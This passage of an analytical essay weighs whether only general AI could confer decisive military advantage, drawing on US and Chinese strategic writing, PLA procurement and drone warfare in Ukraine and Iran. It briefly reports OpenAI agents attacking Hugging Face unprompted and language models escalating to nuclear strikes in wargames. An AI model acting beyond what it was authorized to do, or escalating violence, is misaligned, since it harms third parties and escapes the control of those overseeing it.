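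- Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and fear a bubble. They would buy more ships and long-range weapons. Webster names Narayanan, Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Webster prefers the marathon for now, mainly because a government can later speed up or slow down. A failed sprint could waste hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas a skeptical government that was wrong would have to accept Chinese dominance or spend even more to catch up. His reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the government would notice in time that it needed to sprint. If a lead of a year or two could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, a government that waited for clear evidence might start too late.

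A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief suggests that the decisive military advantage may belong to whoever "can field AI-enabled systems fastest across its force". It objects that the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and a model. If Chinese models are only two or three months behind, as the piece claims, that wait is several times longer than the American lead.

Even some advocates of preparing for superintelligence have come to emphasize adoption. Eric Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, and later that year he and Selina Xu published a *New York Times* article urging Americans to stop obsessing over AGI, according to *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. The positions are compatible because a government can guard against a rival's superintelligence without making its own economy depend on building one.

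### AGI as information technology

Erin Dumbacher's essay for Perry World House groups AGI with the internet, radio and automation. She calls these technologies non-kinetic because they have military effects only when someone connects them to hardware or infrastructure. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for instance, damaged Iran's nuclear program through the centrifuges that its software controlled. She expects rivals to respond to AGI with countermeasures, as they have to earlier technologies, and thinks its most acute effects would come through information, such as leaving leaders unable to tell which reports are true.

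Her categories overlap. She lists autonomy among the kinetic technologies, though an AGI would presumably be able to act autonomously, and a system that could run a drone factory would have effects that a radio could not have. But her comparison does show why AGI would be hard to control by treaty. Arms control has relied on tests and weapons that outsiders could observe or count, and states have cooperated only loosely on technologies that lack them.

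*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025), another essay in the Perry World House series, compares much of the writing about AGI to religious prophecy. Lindsay points out that AI companies, defense contractors and procurement offices all benefit from fear of a Chinese victory. That benefit is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false.

Lindsay also accuses Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie of contradicting themselves in their book on AI. They predict both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. He thinks a theory with such contradictions can justify any conclusion. But the two predictions are compatible, because a missile can hit exactly where its operator aims it even if the operator is badly mistaken about what is there.

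Lindsay is more persuasive about judgment. Soldiers often describe decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors now do much of the observing, automated weapons can do some of the acting, and AI fills gaps in the data with predictions. Somebody still has to decide what the war is for and which risks are acceptable, and Lindsay expects automated forces to depend on such human judgments even more. This would limit AI's usefulness more for a government with confused aims than for one that knew exactly what it wanted.

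### Three kinds of doubt

Webster's camps combine a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a view of how much it would matter. These are separate questions, so people who call themselves skeptics may doubt different things.

| What the skeptic doubts | Examples | What follows for the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI |
|---|---|---|
| That AGI is near | Lindsay; *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* | It could still be true in a later decade |
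| That AGI would be decisive | Narayanan and Kapoor; The Cipher Brief | AGI would not be enough without adoption, but might still be necessary |
| That any AI would be decisive | *The Myth of the AI Race*; Lawfare | It is true only trivially, because nothing would be enough |

Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. An article on Lawfare says American superiority in AI brings benefits "on the margin", too small to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis governments apply to other technologies. Ding and Dafoe, who don't fit neatly into any category, think AI could profoundly change military power and widen the leader's advantage, but only over decades and through many applications at once.

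Uncertainty about AGI need not lead to skepticism. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible, governments should take precautions against the worst outcomes.

The forecast of slow, steady progress looks weaker than it did in 2025. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* described GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, as a normal advance, and said that the best language models still reasoned shallowly and generalized poorly to new problems. But in September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He runs an AI company, but he was arguing for a slower pace, so his claim is hard to dismiss as advertising. If he is right, anyone who advised against preparing for AGI because AI was improving slowly needs a different reason.

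Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He defined AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive field. Faster progress makes his near-certainty about 2041 harder to justify, though it does not prove that anyone will build such a system.

The argument from adoption doesn't depend on any of these forecasts, because it predicts a gap between what AI can do and what organizations get out of it. Rapid progress can widen that gap. Computers opened a similar gap in the 1980s, when, as Ding and Dafoe recall, the economist Robert Solow joked that people saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came only after organizations had changed how they worked and people had learned new skills. The wait may well be longer for an air force than for an office, because an air force has to test each change before using it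 in flight.

### Could AGI automate its own adoption?

A supporter of the race to AGI can accept the history of electricity and still reject a forecast for AI based on it. Electric motors could not install themselves, rearrange a factory or teach anyone to use them, but an AGI might do all three. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because readers would like it to be true, and urges governments to prepare for how different AI may be from earlier technologies.

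Aschenbrenner makes this objection in *Situational Awareness*. He agrees that companies must do a lot of tedious work to fit today's models into their businesses. But he expects AGI to resemble a "drop-in remote worker" who joins a company, reads its documents, talks to colleagues and starts work like any new employee. He thinks such workers may arrive before companies have finished integrating weaker models. If so, the benefits could arrive suddenly after years of disappointment.

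This reply addresses the shortage of skilled people, one of the main causes of delay in Ding and Dafoe's account. Russia had only a few excellent specialists in electric mines, whereas a state with AGI could make a million copies of a good engineer and send some to every base and shipyard. The copies could rewrite old software, draft training manuals and redesign production lines. In the numerical example above, if AGI made research and development ten times as fast and also cut adoption from five years to two, the whole process would take 2.5 years instead of ten.

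Resistance to change was a bottleneck as well as expertise. American captains resisted radio because it weakened their authority, and more electricians would not have changed their minds. An AGI could recommend closing a command or retiring a type of ship, but a government would still have to overrule the officers and legislators who objected. Competition helps solve this problem in business, where a new company built around AI can take customers from one that refuses to change, but a start-up cannot replace the navy.

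Testing might also take longer as AI becomes more independent. A commander can check a sonar classifier against recordings, but a system that reorganizes a supply network can fail in ways nobody thought to test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked gave commanders good reason to be cautious. A government could skip the tests to save time, but it would risk fielding a force it did not fully control.

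Fear can make institutions move much faster, as it did when Britain went from having 154 airplanes to producing 30,000 a year. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also set aside its usual rules. Even then, it would need factories, materials and time to build. Automated adoption therefore seems most plausible for cyberweapons and planning software, and least plausible for submarines and missile shields.

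If the reply is right, it also strengthens the case that only general AI could be decisive. A specialized classifier cannot retrain crews or reorganize a fleet, whereas an AGI perhaps could. But people can do both with ordinary software, so a state without AGI might make the same changes more slowly. Whether that would be too slow depends on its rival's lead.

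## What Chinese military writers expect from general and narrow AI

Most American writers have China in mind as the rival, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have their own theory of how AI will change war. In this theory, the side that senses, decides and strikes fastest can paralyze its opponent. Many specialized systems working together could provide much of that speed, and the PLA has not mentioned AGI in its published goals for 2027. But two professors at its highest academy have written that AGI will disrupt ideas about war far more than tanks or computer networks did.

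### From machines to networks to AI

Chinese strategists divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization replaced marching infantry with tanks, aircraft and armored vehicles. Informatization connected these forces through sensors, computers and networks. Intelligentization adds AI that analyzes the data and helps commanders decide. According to CISTEC (2025), a Japanese export-control center, the term "intelligentized war" first appeared clearly in China's defense white paper of July 2019, which described this kind of war as only beginning to emerge. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) calls intelligentization the focus of China's recent military reforms.

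The PLA's goal for 2027, which Beijing announced in October 2020, is to speed up all three stages together rather than finish one before starting the next. The stages still depend on one another. Software that recognizes warships, for example, can't help a missile battery unless a network carries its findings there. Much of intelligentization is therefore the slow adoption that Ding and Dafoe describe.

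The PLA wants AI mainly for what it calls "system destruction warfare". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this as paralyzing an opponent by striking whatever holds its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. Since 2021, PLA writers have also discussed "multi-domain precision warfare", in which AI helps commanders find the weak points in an opponent's system and strike them with forces of every kind.

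Instead of sinking every ship in an American fleet sailing to defend Taiwan, the PLA could jam the satellites that pass targets to the fleet and hit the headquarters that coordinates its aircraft, so that each ship had to fight alone. The PLA would need to act quickly because ships move. At 30 knots, a destroyer covers 15 nautical miles in 30 minutes but only 1.5 in three minutes. Cutting the delay between spotting the ship and firing from 30 minutes to three would therefore shrink the area where the ship could be to a hundredth of its size. Specialized software could do most of this work, which involves recognizing ships, combining sensor data and matching weapons to targets.

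### Doctrine and opinion

Outsiders learn about this theory from texts that carry very different weight.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines | The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA | Set priorities and the threats to prepare for, but the text is secret |
| Joint Operations Outline (Trial), 2020 | The same commission | Tells the services how to fight together, and heads a series of more detailed doctrine |
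| The 2019 white paper and the goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049 | China's leadership | Tell the public and foreign governments what Beijing wants them to know |
| Multi-domain precision warfare | PLA writers, since 2021 | Links the secret guidelines to the doctrine |
| Articles in *PLA Daily* | Individual officers and professors | Explore ideas, after editors have checked them against official positions |

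The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has to infer what the secret guidelines contain. Its analysts judge in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the commission probably began revising them in late 2022. They expect gradual changes rather than a transformation, with renewed attention to intelligentization and competition with the United States. The same report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, says China expects the next revolution in military affairs when armed forces "fully integrate" AI and other computing technologies. Aschenbrenner instead places the turning point at the invention of superintelligence.

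Doctrine also changes slowly. Before the Outline of 2020, the PLA was working from doctrine it had issued in 1999, and its leaders have complained that they cannot update the texts as they learn. An officer's essay can therefore be years ahead of doctrine, or explore an idea that never becomes doctrine.

### Two professors on AGI

On January 21, 2025, *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, devoted a full page to Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng belong to the College of Joint Operations at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

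An editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, but the article does not keep to this definition. Rong and Hu write that AGI's reactions and breadth of knowledge far exceed human capability, but later that it may "perhaps one day" surpass people. They also call large language models a representative form of AGI. By that definition, an officer who asks a chatbot to summarize an intelligence report is already using an early AGI, and the contrast between general and narrow AI is between language models and single-purpose tools.

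Rong and Hu think large models only make existing weapons smarter and cannot bring about a real military revolution. They concede that cyberweapons raised great hopes that now look exaggerated. But they think AGI is different, mainly because it would speed up scientific and technological progress, which is also the center of Aschenbrenner's argument. Rong and Hu do not say how much faster research would become or how long one country could stay ahead.

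Rong and Hu expect AGI to improve autonomous weapons of every kind, whose speed and numbers would make attack easier than defense. Striking first would then be the best defense, which would make war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues fear early attacks on AI projects, whereas Rong and Hu describe an ordinary arms race in which both sides already have the weapons.

The article gives equal weight to what AGI could do to people's minds. A state might use deepfakes and false battlefield reports to shape opinion before a conflict began, and perhaps break an enemy's will to fight without bloodshed. Rong and Hu say early signs of this have appeared in recent local wars, but they give no case in which such methods decided one. Zweibelson's story of Taiwan losing the will to resist overnight has the same weakness.

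About half of the article concerns AGI's limits. It argues that AGI would reduce miscalculation but could not remove uncertainty from war. AGI would also create an "artificial intelligence fog", because people have no experience with it and cannot see how it reaches its conclusions. Accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. Rong and Hu doubt that humans could control an intelligence greater than their own. They insist that AI must remain under human oversight, because it cannot reproduce the values and experience that they call "human nature".

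They see a dilemma in using AGI as a deterrent. If people keep the authority to fire, AGI loses much of its power to frighten an enemy, but if AGI has that authority, machines decide who lives and dies. As a warning, they cite wargames in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral starting position. (They credit the research to Cornell University, which only hosted the website where the paper appeared. The researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech and elsewhere, and all five models they tested tended to escalate.)

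One of these limits makes a lasting monopoly less likely. Rong and Hu think AGI would be easy to use, easy to combine with weapons and particularly prone to spread, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technology. If they are right, the first country to develop AGI might have only a short time to exploit it. They still name an adversary's "AGI surprise strike" as one of two top priorities, along with how to cooperate with AGI. The two views are compatible if the danger lies in the brief period before everyone else catches up.

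### How much authority the article carries

As a wargame designer, Hu knows how simulations go wrong, so his claim that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war should be taken seriously. But his standing does not make the article policy. It appeared on page 7, in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. In the newspaper's afterword, the writer urges patience, saying that every time people think they have covered 90 percent of the way from specialized to general AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10 percent.

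The article's English translator found no visible follow-up. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writers turned to practical matters such as installing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, buying equipment, and connecting AI to command networks. The article therefore shows that an instructor of senior commanders can write in the army's newspaper about AGI as a possible upheaval, but not that the PLA is planning around one.

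### What the PLA orders and rehearses

The PLA's procurement requests are better evidence of its plans than what military writers say. Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the examples they describe are for software that does a single task, such as recognizing submarines from sonar data, helping torpedoes find their targets, spotting camouflaged soldiers, calculating satellites' orbits or measuring bomb damage from drone pictures. Another request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

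Other requests are for general models. One is for a system that would combine large models handling video, images, speech, text and code to predict political events. Another is for a language model that would gather information on people the PLA might want to influence.

These data do not show what share of the systems is specialized. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or military task, because some requests were too vague and others combined several techniques or tasks. Smaller samples cover other documents. CSET examined equipment contracts from 2020, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines who won later contracts. Reuters, in a story reprinted by BusinessWorld, searched for tenders that named particular models.

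| Documents | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment contracts, 2020 | 343 AI-related contracts, from a set of more than 66,000 procurement records | The PLA was already buying commercial AI |
| Contract awards, 2023–24 | 2,857 awards to 1,560 organizations | State-owned firms and research institutions with old ties to the PLA lead |
| Requests for proposals, 2023–24 | More than 9,000 | The PLA is experimenting in every domain, especially with sensing at sea and in space |
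| Tenders seen by Reuters, 2025 | A dozen that indicated DeepSeek, one that named Alibaba's Qwen | DeepSeek is the PLA's favorite among Chinese language models |

All four samples leave out secret purchases. The 9,000 requests also lean toward small commercial projects, because the PLA publishes them to attract companies that have not worked with it before. Most have small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapon. A Chinese AGI project would be far too large to show up in a six-month tender, so the requests provide almost no evidence about whether the state is pursuing AGI elsewhere. They are good evidence of what PLA units want soon, but they don't show whether any of the products worked.

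Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defense contracts in 2023 and 2024. They covered tracking fast-moving targets, making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, and quickly generating designs for underwater drones. The design work bears on the claim that decisive advantage requires general AI, because a specialized tool is speeding up one kind of invention, although engineers still have to build the drone and test it at sea.

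The distinction between specialized and general systems is becoming less clear in China too, as developers adapt general models to limited tasks. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, as a preferred base for Chinese military tools. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, though it relies partly on a contractor's own claims.

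According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report highlights three uses of language models: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring false content to its audience. The previous year's report explained the PLA's interest in false content by citing Chinese military researchers, who had complained that the PLA lacked people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda.

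In *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, Remler (2026) finds Chinese models good enough for some intelligence and planning work but not for most battlefield use. Large models need too much power for the computers on board a weapon, and a missile moves too fast to wait for an answer from a distant datacenter. Jamming and damaged sensors add to the difficulty. Remler regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems rather than fundamental limits. Developers can already train small models to imitate large ones, which keeps most of the ability on a narrow range of tasks while using a fraction of the computing resources. A general model may therefore be used on the battlefield in the form of several specialized models trained from it.

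In 2024, the PLA rehearsed striking sea and land targets, attacking American forces in the Pacific and blocking ports. According to the Department of War, at least one revised course at the National Defense University requires officers to complete three scenarios as a theater commander, which prepares them for a war that people command.

The PLA doubts its officers' judgment and, according to Probasco and her colleagues, sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If Biddle is right that the value of good weapons depends on the skill of the people using them, these aids could matter more than another missile. But the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Rong and Hu's warning about practical experience applies to the software too. Inexperienced officers using software untested in a major war may not notice when its advice is bad.

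NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes the PLA's hope for a "battle brain" that would support command across the force, which Chinese researchers see as the next development but a distant one. It adds that outsiders cannot measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, says in Global Net Platform's *China's Military Bet on Future* that some of the practical near-term uses of AI are in processing intelligence faster.

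### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Americans who want to race to AGI often assume that China is racing too. Whether it is depends on whom one means by "China".

Some Chinese laboratories openly aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Remler reports that Moonshot and Zhipu, two companies that grew out of Tsinghua University, have a similar vision. He thinks people often overstate Chinese developers' focus on applications, since these developers also build large flagship models.

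The government's plans instead emphasize AI adoption. The AI+ plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and the 15th Five-Year Plan has since made the initiative a priority. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* summarizes other analysts' views on AGI's place in Chinese strategy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down AGI effort. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar view in February 2026, noting that policy documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi Jinping did not use the term at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation disagreed, writing in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy.

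Part of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that helps with many kinds of office work. A city that promises to promote it may only want its factories to use more software. The translator thinks most of Johnson's evidence fits the "general-purpose" meaning better. The *PLA Daily* article is less ambiguous, because Rong and Hu give the Chinese phrase once and then write "AGI" in English letters.

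The adoption targets are weaker evidence that China is not pursuing AGI than they seem, since a government can spread today's AI and pursue AGI at the same time. Xi's silence is somewhat better evidence, because Chinese officials take their priorities from what he says. But neither is much evidence about secret military work, and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not observe the defense sector. The *PLA Daily* article shows that officers have thought about AGI, but not that the military has a program to build it.

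Beijing may not need such a program to benefit from AGI. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the state tries to make civilian advances available to the PLA, and Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party's requests. If DeepSeek built an AGI, the PLA could ask for it. The PLA would still have to put the system to use, and Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow this down.

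A shortage of chips may also explain the emphasis on adoption. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A country with so much less computing power has good reason to make the most of its existing models, even if its leaders think AGI would be very valuable. If the shortage is the reason, China's priorities could change quickly once it had more chips.

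Remler argues against focusing on the race, because ranking China against the United States makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He wants the government to test what Chinese systems can do to Americans, whoever is ahead. This is sensible advice for defending a power grid, but it cannot replace an estimate of the lead, because a decisive advantage would require a lead.

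### What would be decisive

One of the PLA's aims for 2027 is to be capable of "strategic decisive victory", which the Department of War takes to mean winning a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses, even if the United States intervenes. This is close to the weaker standard of decisive military advantage, but limited to one region. Another aim, "strategic counterbalance", calls for nuclear and other forces strong enough to deter or restrain American involvement. The two aims are compatible only if nuclear deterrence still works. The PLA is therefore planning to win a regional war while its nuclear weapons restrain the United States, a much narrower goal than global dominance through superintelligence. The deadline at the end of 2027 also leaves little time to develop weapons that depend on AI that doesn't yet exist.

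The PLA regards information as the decisive element in such a war. According to its doctrine, the side that keeps a clear picture of the battle and blinds its opponent should win. Probasco and her colleagues add that the PLA also sees psychological warfare with AI as a decisive means of reaching political goals without open conflict. The PLA has asked for a system that would collect audio, video and text in at least ten languages and generate fake scenes from them. Beijing has also published the personal details of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda. These efforts show what the PLA hopes to achieve, but they aren't evidence that Taiwan's will to resist has weakened.

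None of these Chinese texts claims that only general AI could be decisive. Rong and Hu come closest when they contrast AGI with technologies that merely improve existing weapons. This would amount to the claim if they counted today's AI among those technologies, but in the same passage they write that the AI already used in autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis and logistics is hard to dismiss as "mere 'enabling'". They worry more about falling behind, and say that a much weaker opponent "may have no opportunity to act at all", which implies that AGI might be enough for a decisive advantage, not that it is required.

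The PLA's procurement requests are consistent with a strategy of seeking advantage through many separate improvements, several of which target American strengths. For example, Probasco and her colleagues found many requests for tools to detect submarines, an area in which the United States is ahead.

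## What specialized systems have delivered in recent wars

China's armed forces are buying specialized AI that nobody has yet used in a war between great powers. Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States have used similar systems in combat, and their experience is the best available test of the claim that only general AI can be decisive. One clear case of a narrow system deciding a war would refute the claim, but the absence of such a case supports it only weakly, because the combatants have tested drone guidance and targeting software but not, for example, sensor networks for finding submarines.

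### Ukraine's guided drones

Ukraine's most common attack drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Russian jammers can cut the radio link as the drone nears its target. Terminal guidance gets around this with machine vision, software that recognizes things in images. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone then flies the last few hundred meters on its own. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the reporter Kollen Post compares this very narrow use of AI to focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells its modules for about $70 each.

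The gains seem to be large. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, reports that guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It also reports that crews could often achieve with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. The second finding follows from the first, because each hit takes five to ten drones on average at the lower rate and fewer than one and a half at the higher rate.

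The evidence is weaker than the precise numbers suggest. Kateryna Bondar based the report on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who profit from drone sales. A drone also counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The founder of The Fourth Law gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20 to 80 percent, but he was describing preliminary results from one brigade that used his product. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Crews may also save their guided drones for easier targets or better weather, which would exaggerate the benefit.

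Few drones had this guidance at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of 1 percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that its factories built that year. Bondar estimated in early 2025 that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of that year's purchases. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". Guidance alone could not produce that increase, because if half of a fleet hits four times as often, the whole fleet hits only two and a half times as often. A twelvefold increase would also require buying almost five times as many drones.

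Drones have become the deadliest weapons of the war in Ukraine. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* cites a *New York Times* investigation that attributed 70 percent of deaths and injuries to them. *Engines of war* reports that RUSI, a British defense institute, credits short-range drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine has damaged or destroyed. But these figures cover all drones, and human pilots steered nearly all of those built in 2024 right up to the target, so the figures are mainly evidence of what cheap aircraft and skilled pilots can do.

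Despite the heavy casualties, neither side has broken through. Paul Scharre, a military analyst at CNAS, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that constant drone surveillance has made it hard for either side to mass its forces. Each army loses troops when it gathers them, so it cannot easily exploit a gap in the enemy's line. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and again in 2025.

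In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine carried out its first attack without any infantry. Dozens of ground robots and drones cleared mines and destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. People controlled all the machines remotely. The attack showed that robots can do some of the infantry's most dangerous work, but it did not show that they can hold the ground afterwards.

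Ukraine did better at sea. It used explosive drone boats and antiship missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years and damage dozens more. Scharre puts the price of a drone boat at about $300,000, while the warship it cripples may have cost hundreds of millions. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet it broke the power of a much larger fleet. No system in this war has come closer to being decisive, but remote operators steered most of the boats, and Russia kept fighting on land.

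### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting lasted 39 days. The attackers killed much of Iran's leadership and shattered its air defenses. Mark Gunzinger, an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, says the attackers had air superiority "within two days, if that" (quoted in Wise 2026, *We're in a New Kind of War*). By Scharre's count, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes.

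Iran responded by firing more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries across the region. The attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 early-warning plane, and hit several radars. Seven American service members died. When Scharre published his essay in June, the Iranian government was still in power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. He concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives.

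Iran had been preparing for this kind of war for four decades. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it flew its first prototype drone, the Mohajer-1, in 1985 to watch Iraqi troops, and later became a leading supplier of armed drones because it did not want to depend on foreign powers or expensive aircraft. In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call this approach "precise mass", the use of large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous and accurate weapons.

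Large drone and missile attacks deplete defenses that can stop smaller ones. In 2026 Iran launched more than 20 times as many drones and missiles as in its failed April 2024 attack on Israel, and Scharre writes that the United States used up about half of its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles. Replacing the interceptors will take years.

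Scharre emphasizes the imbalance in cost. A Patriot missile costs $4 million, while a Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. At the higher figure, one Patriot costs as much as 114 Shaheds. But this comparison leaves out the value of the drone's target. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is worthwhile as long as there are enough interceptors. The imbalance also may not last, because the Merops, an American drone that hunts other drones, costs about $15,000.

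Wartime counts may be unreliable. Scharre writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian missiles and drones, about a quarter of the 6,600 he says Iran launched. He also describes the defenses as effective, so the 1,700 figure probably dates from earlier in the war. Figures for the share of drones are more consistent. Zakaria, in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, reports that drones made up about 71 percent of recorded strikes on Gulf states in the first week, and Scharre's totals imply 67 percent for the whole war. Scharre wants the Pentagon to buy many more cheap drones, so he has a reason to stress how well Iran's drones performed.

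Other analysts agree that the outcome was less one-sided than the campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* describes the war as a showcase for American precision weapons that also exposed serious vulnerabilities, and faults Washington for lacking a strategy to turn military force into a political result. Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (July 2026), a summary of an interview with Scharre, went further and said that Iran "appears to have emerged with the advantage". Iran lost much of its leadership and most of its air defenses, so it is hard to call the outcome an Iranian victory. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the United States did not get what it wanted.

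Iran's resistance is also weak evidence about specialized AI. Scharre notes that most of today's drones have a remote pilot or use simple automation, such as flying between preset points. Iran kept hitting back with cheap weapons that mostly needed no AI, against an opponent with some of the best AI in the world.

### Cheaper damage, better campaigns and won wars

A weapon that does more damage for its price may not help its owner win a campaign, and winning a campaign may not win the war. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* reports that fewer than one in ten of Russia's Shahed drones reached its target, so at $35,000 each, Russia spent more than $350,000 on drones for every hit. They were still the most cost-effective of its long-range weapons. Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones between September 2022 and December 2024, most of them on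 that basis, but Ukraine kept fighting.

| Weapons | More damage for the money? | Advantage in a campaign? | Decided the war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Yes, though the size of the gain is uncertain | Hard to separate from the effect of ordinary drones | No |
| Ukrainian drone boats and antiship missiles | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes, in the Black Sea | No |
| Iranian missiles and drones | Yes, especially against costly interceptors | Partly: they kept Iran in the fight and drained American stocks | No, though they helped to deny the United States its aims |
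| American and Israeli air power, with AI-assisted planning | Often not, because many of the weapons are expensive | Yes, in the air | No |

The United States did not send an army to occupy Iran (last row), and better weapons could not have made up for a missing political strategy. A government with narrower aims, such as destroying Iran's air force, could have counted the same campaign as a complete success. The war is therefore evidence against the idea that precise strikes alone can force a determined government to give in, but it does not show how a full invasion would have gone. Scharre recalls that in 2003 an invasion with precision weapons took Baghdad in three weeks.

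### Why both sides can grow deadlier without either pulling ahead

Soldiers recover crashed drones, and Bondar reports that an enemy can copy new hardware within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to reverse-engineer, and Ukraine hopes this will preserve its lead. But Russia can write its own software without Ukraine's code, because much of the underlying software is free to download. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, an attack drone that homes in on its target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. The title of Bondar's later report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), describes a much broader effort.

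A formula from the First World War shows what happens when both sides have the technology. The Lanchester square law applies to battles in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. It gives each side a fighting strength of

quality × (number of units)²,

where quality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. The side with the higher total wins. If guidance makes both sides' drones four times as likely to hit, both totals quadruple and the winner stays the same. Losses simply come four times as fast. If only one side has the guidance, its strength quadruples, which is worth as much as doubling its numbers. That helps a great deal, but a side outnumbered three to one would need units nine times as good as the enemy's to break even.

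The formula also suggests how narrow AI might be decisive even when nobody has a monopoly on the software. Suppose two countries have identical drones and one has twice as many. The larger fleet is four times as strong, and in the model it destroys the entire smaller fleet while keeping 87 percent of its own drones. Real forces spread out, hide and replace their losses, so the result would be less lopsided, but a country that greatly outproduced its rival could still gain a lasting lead.

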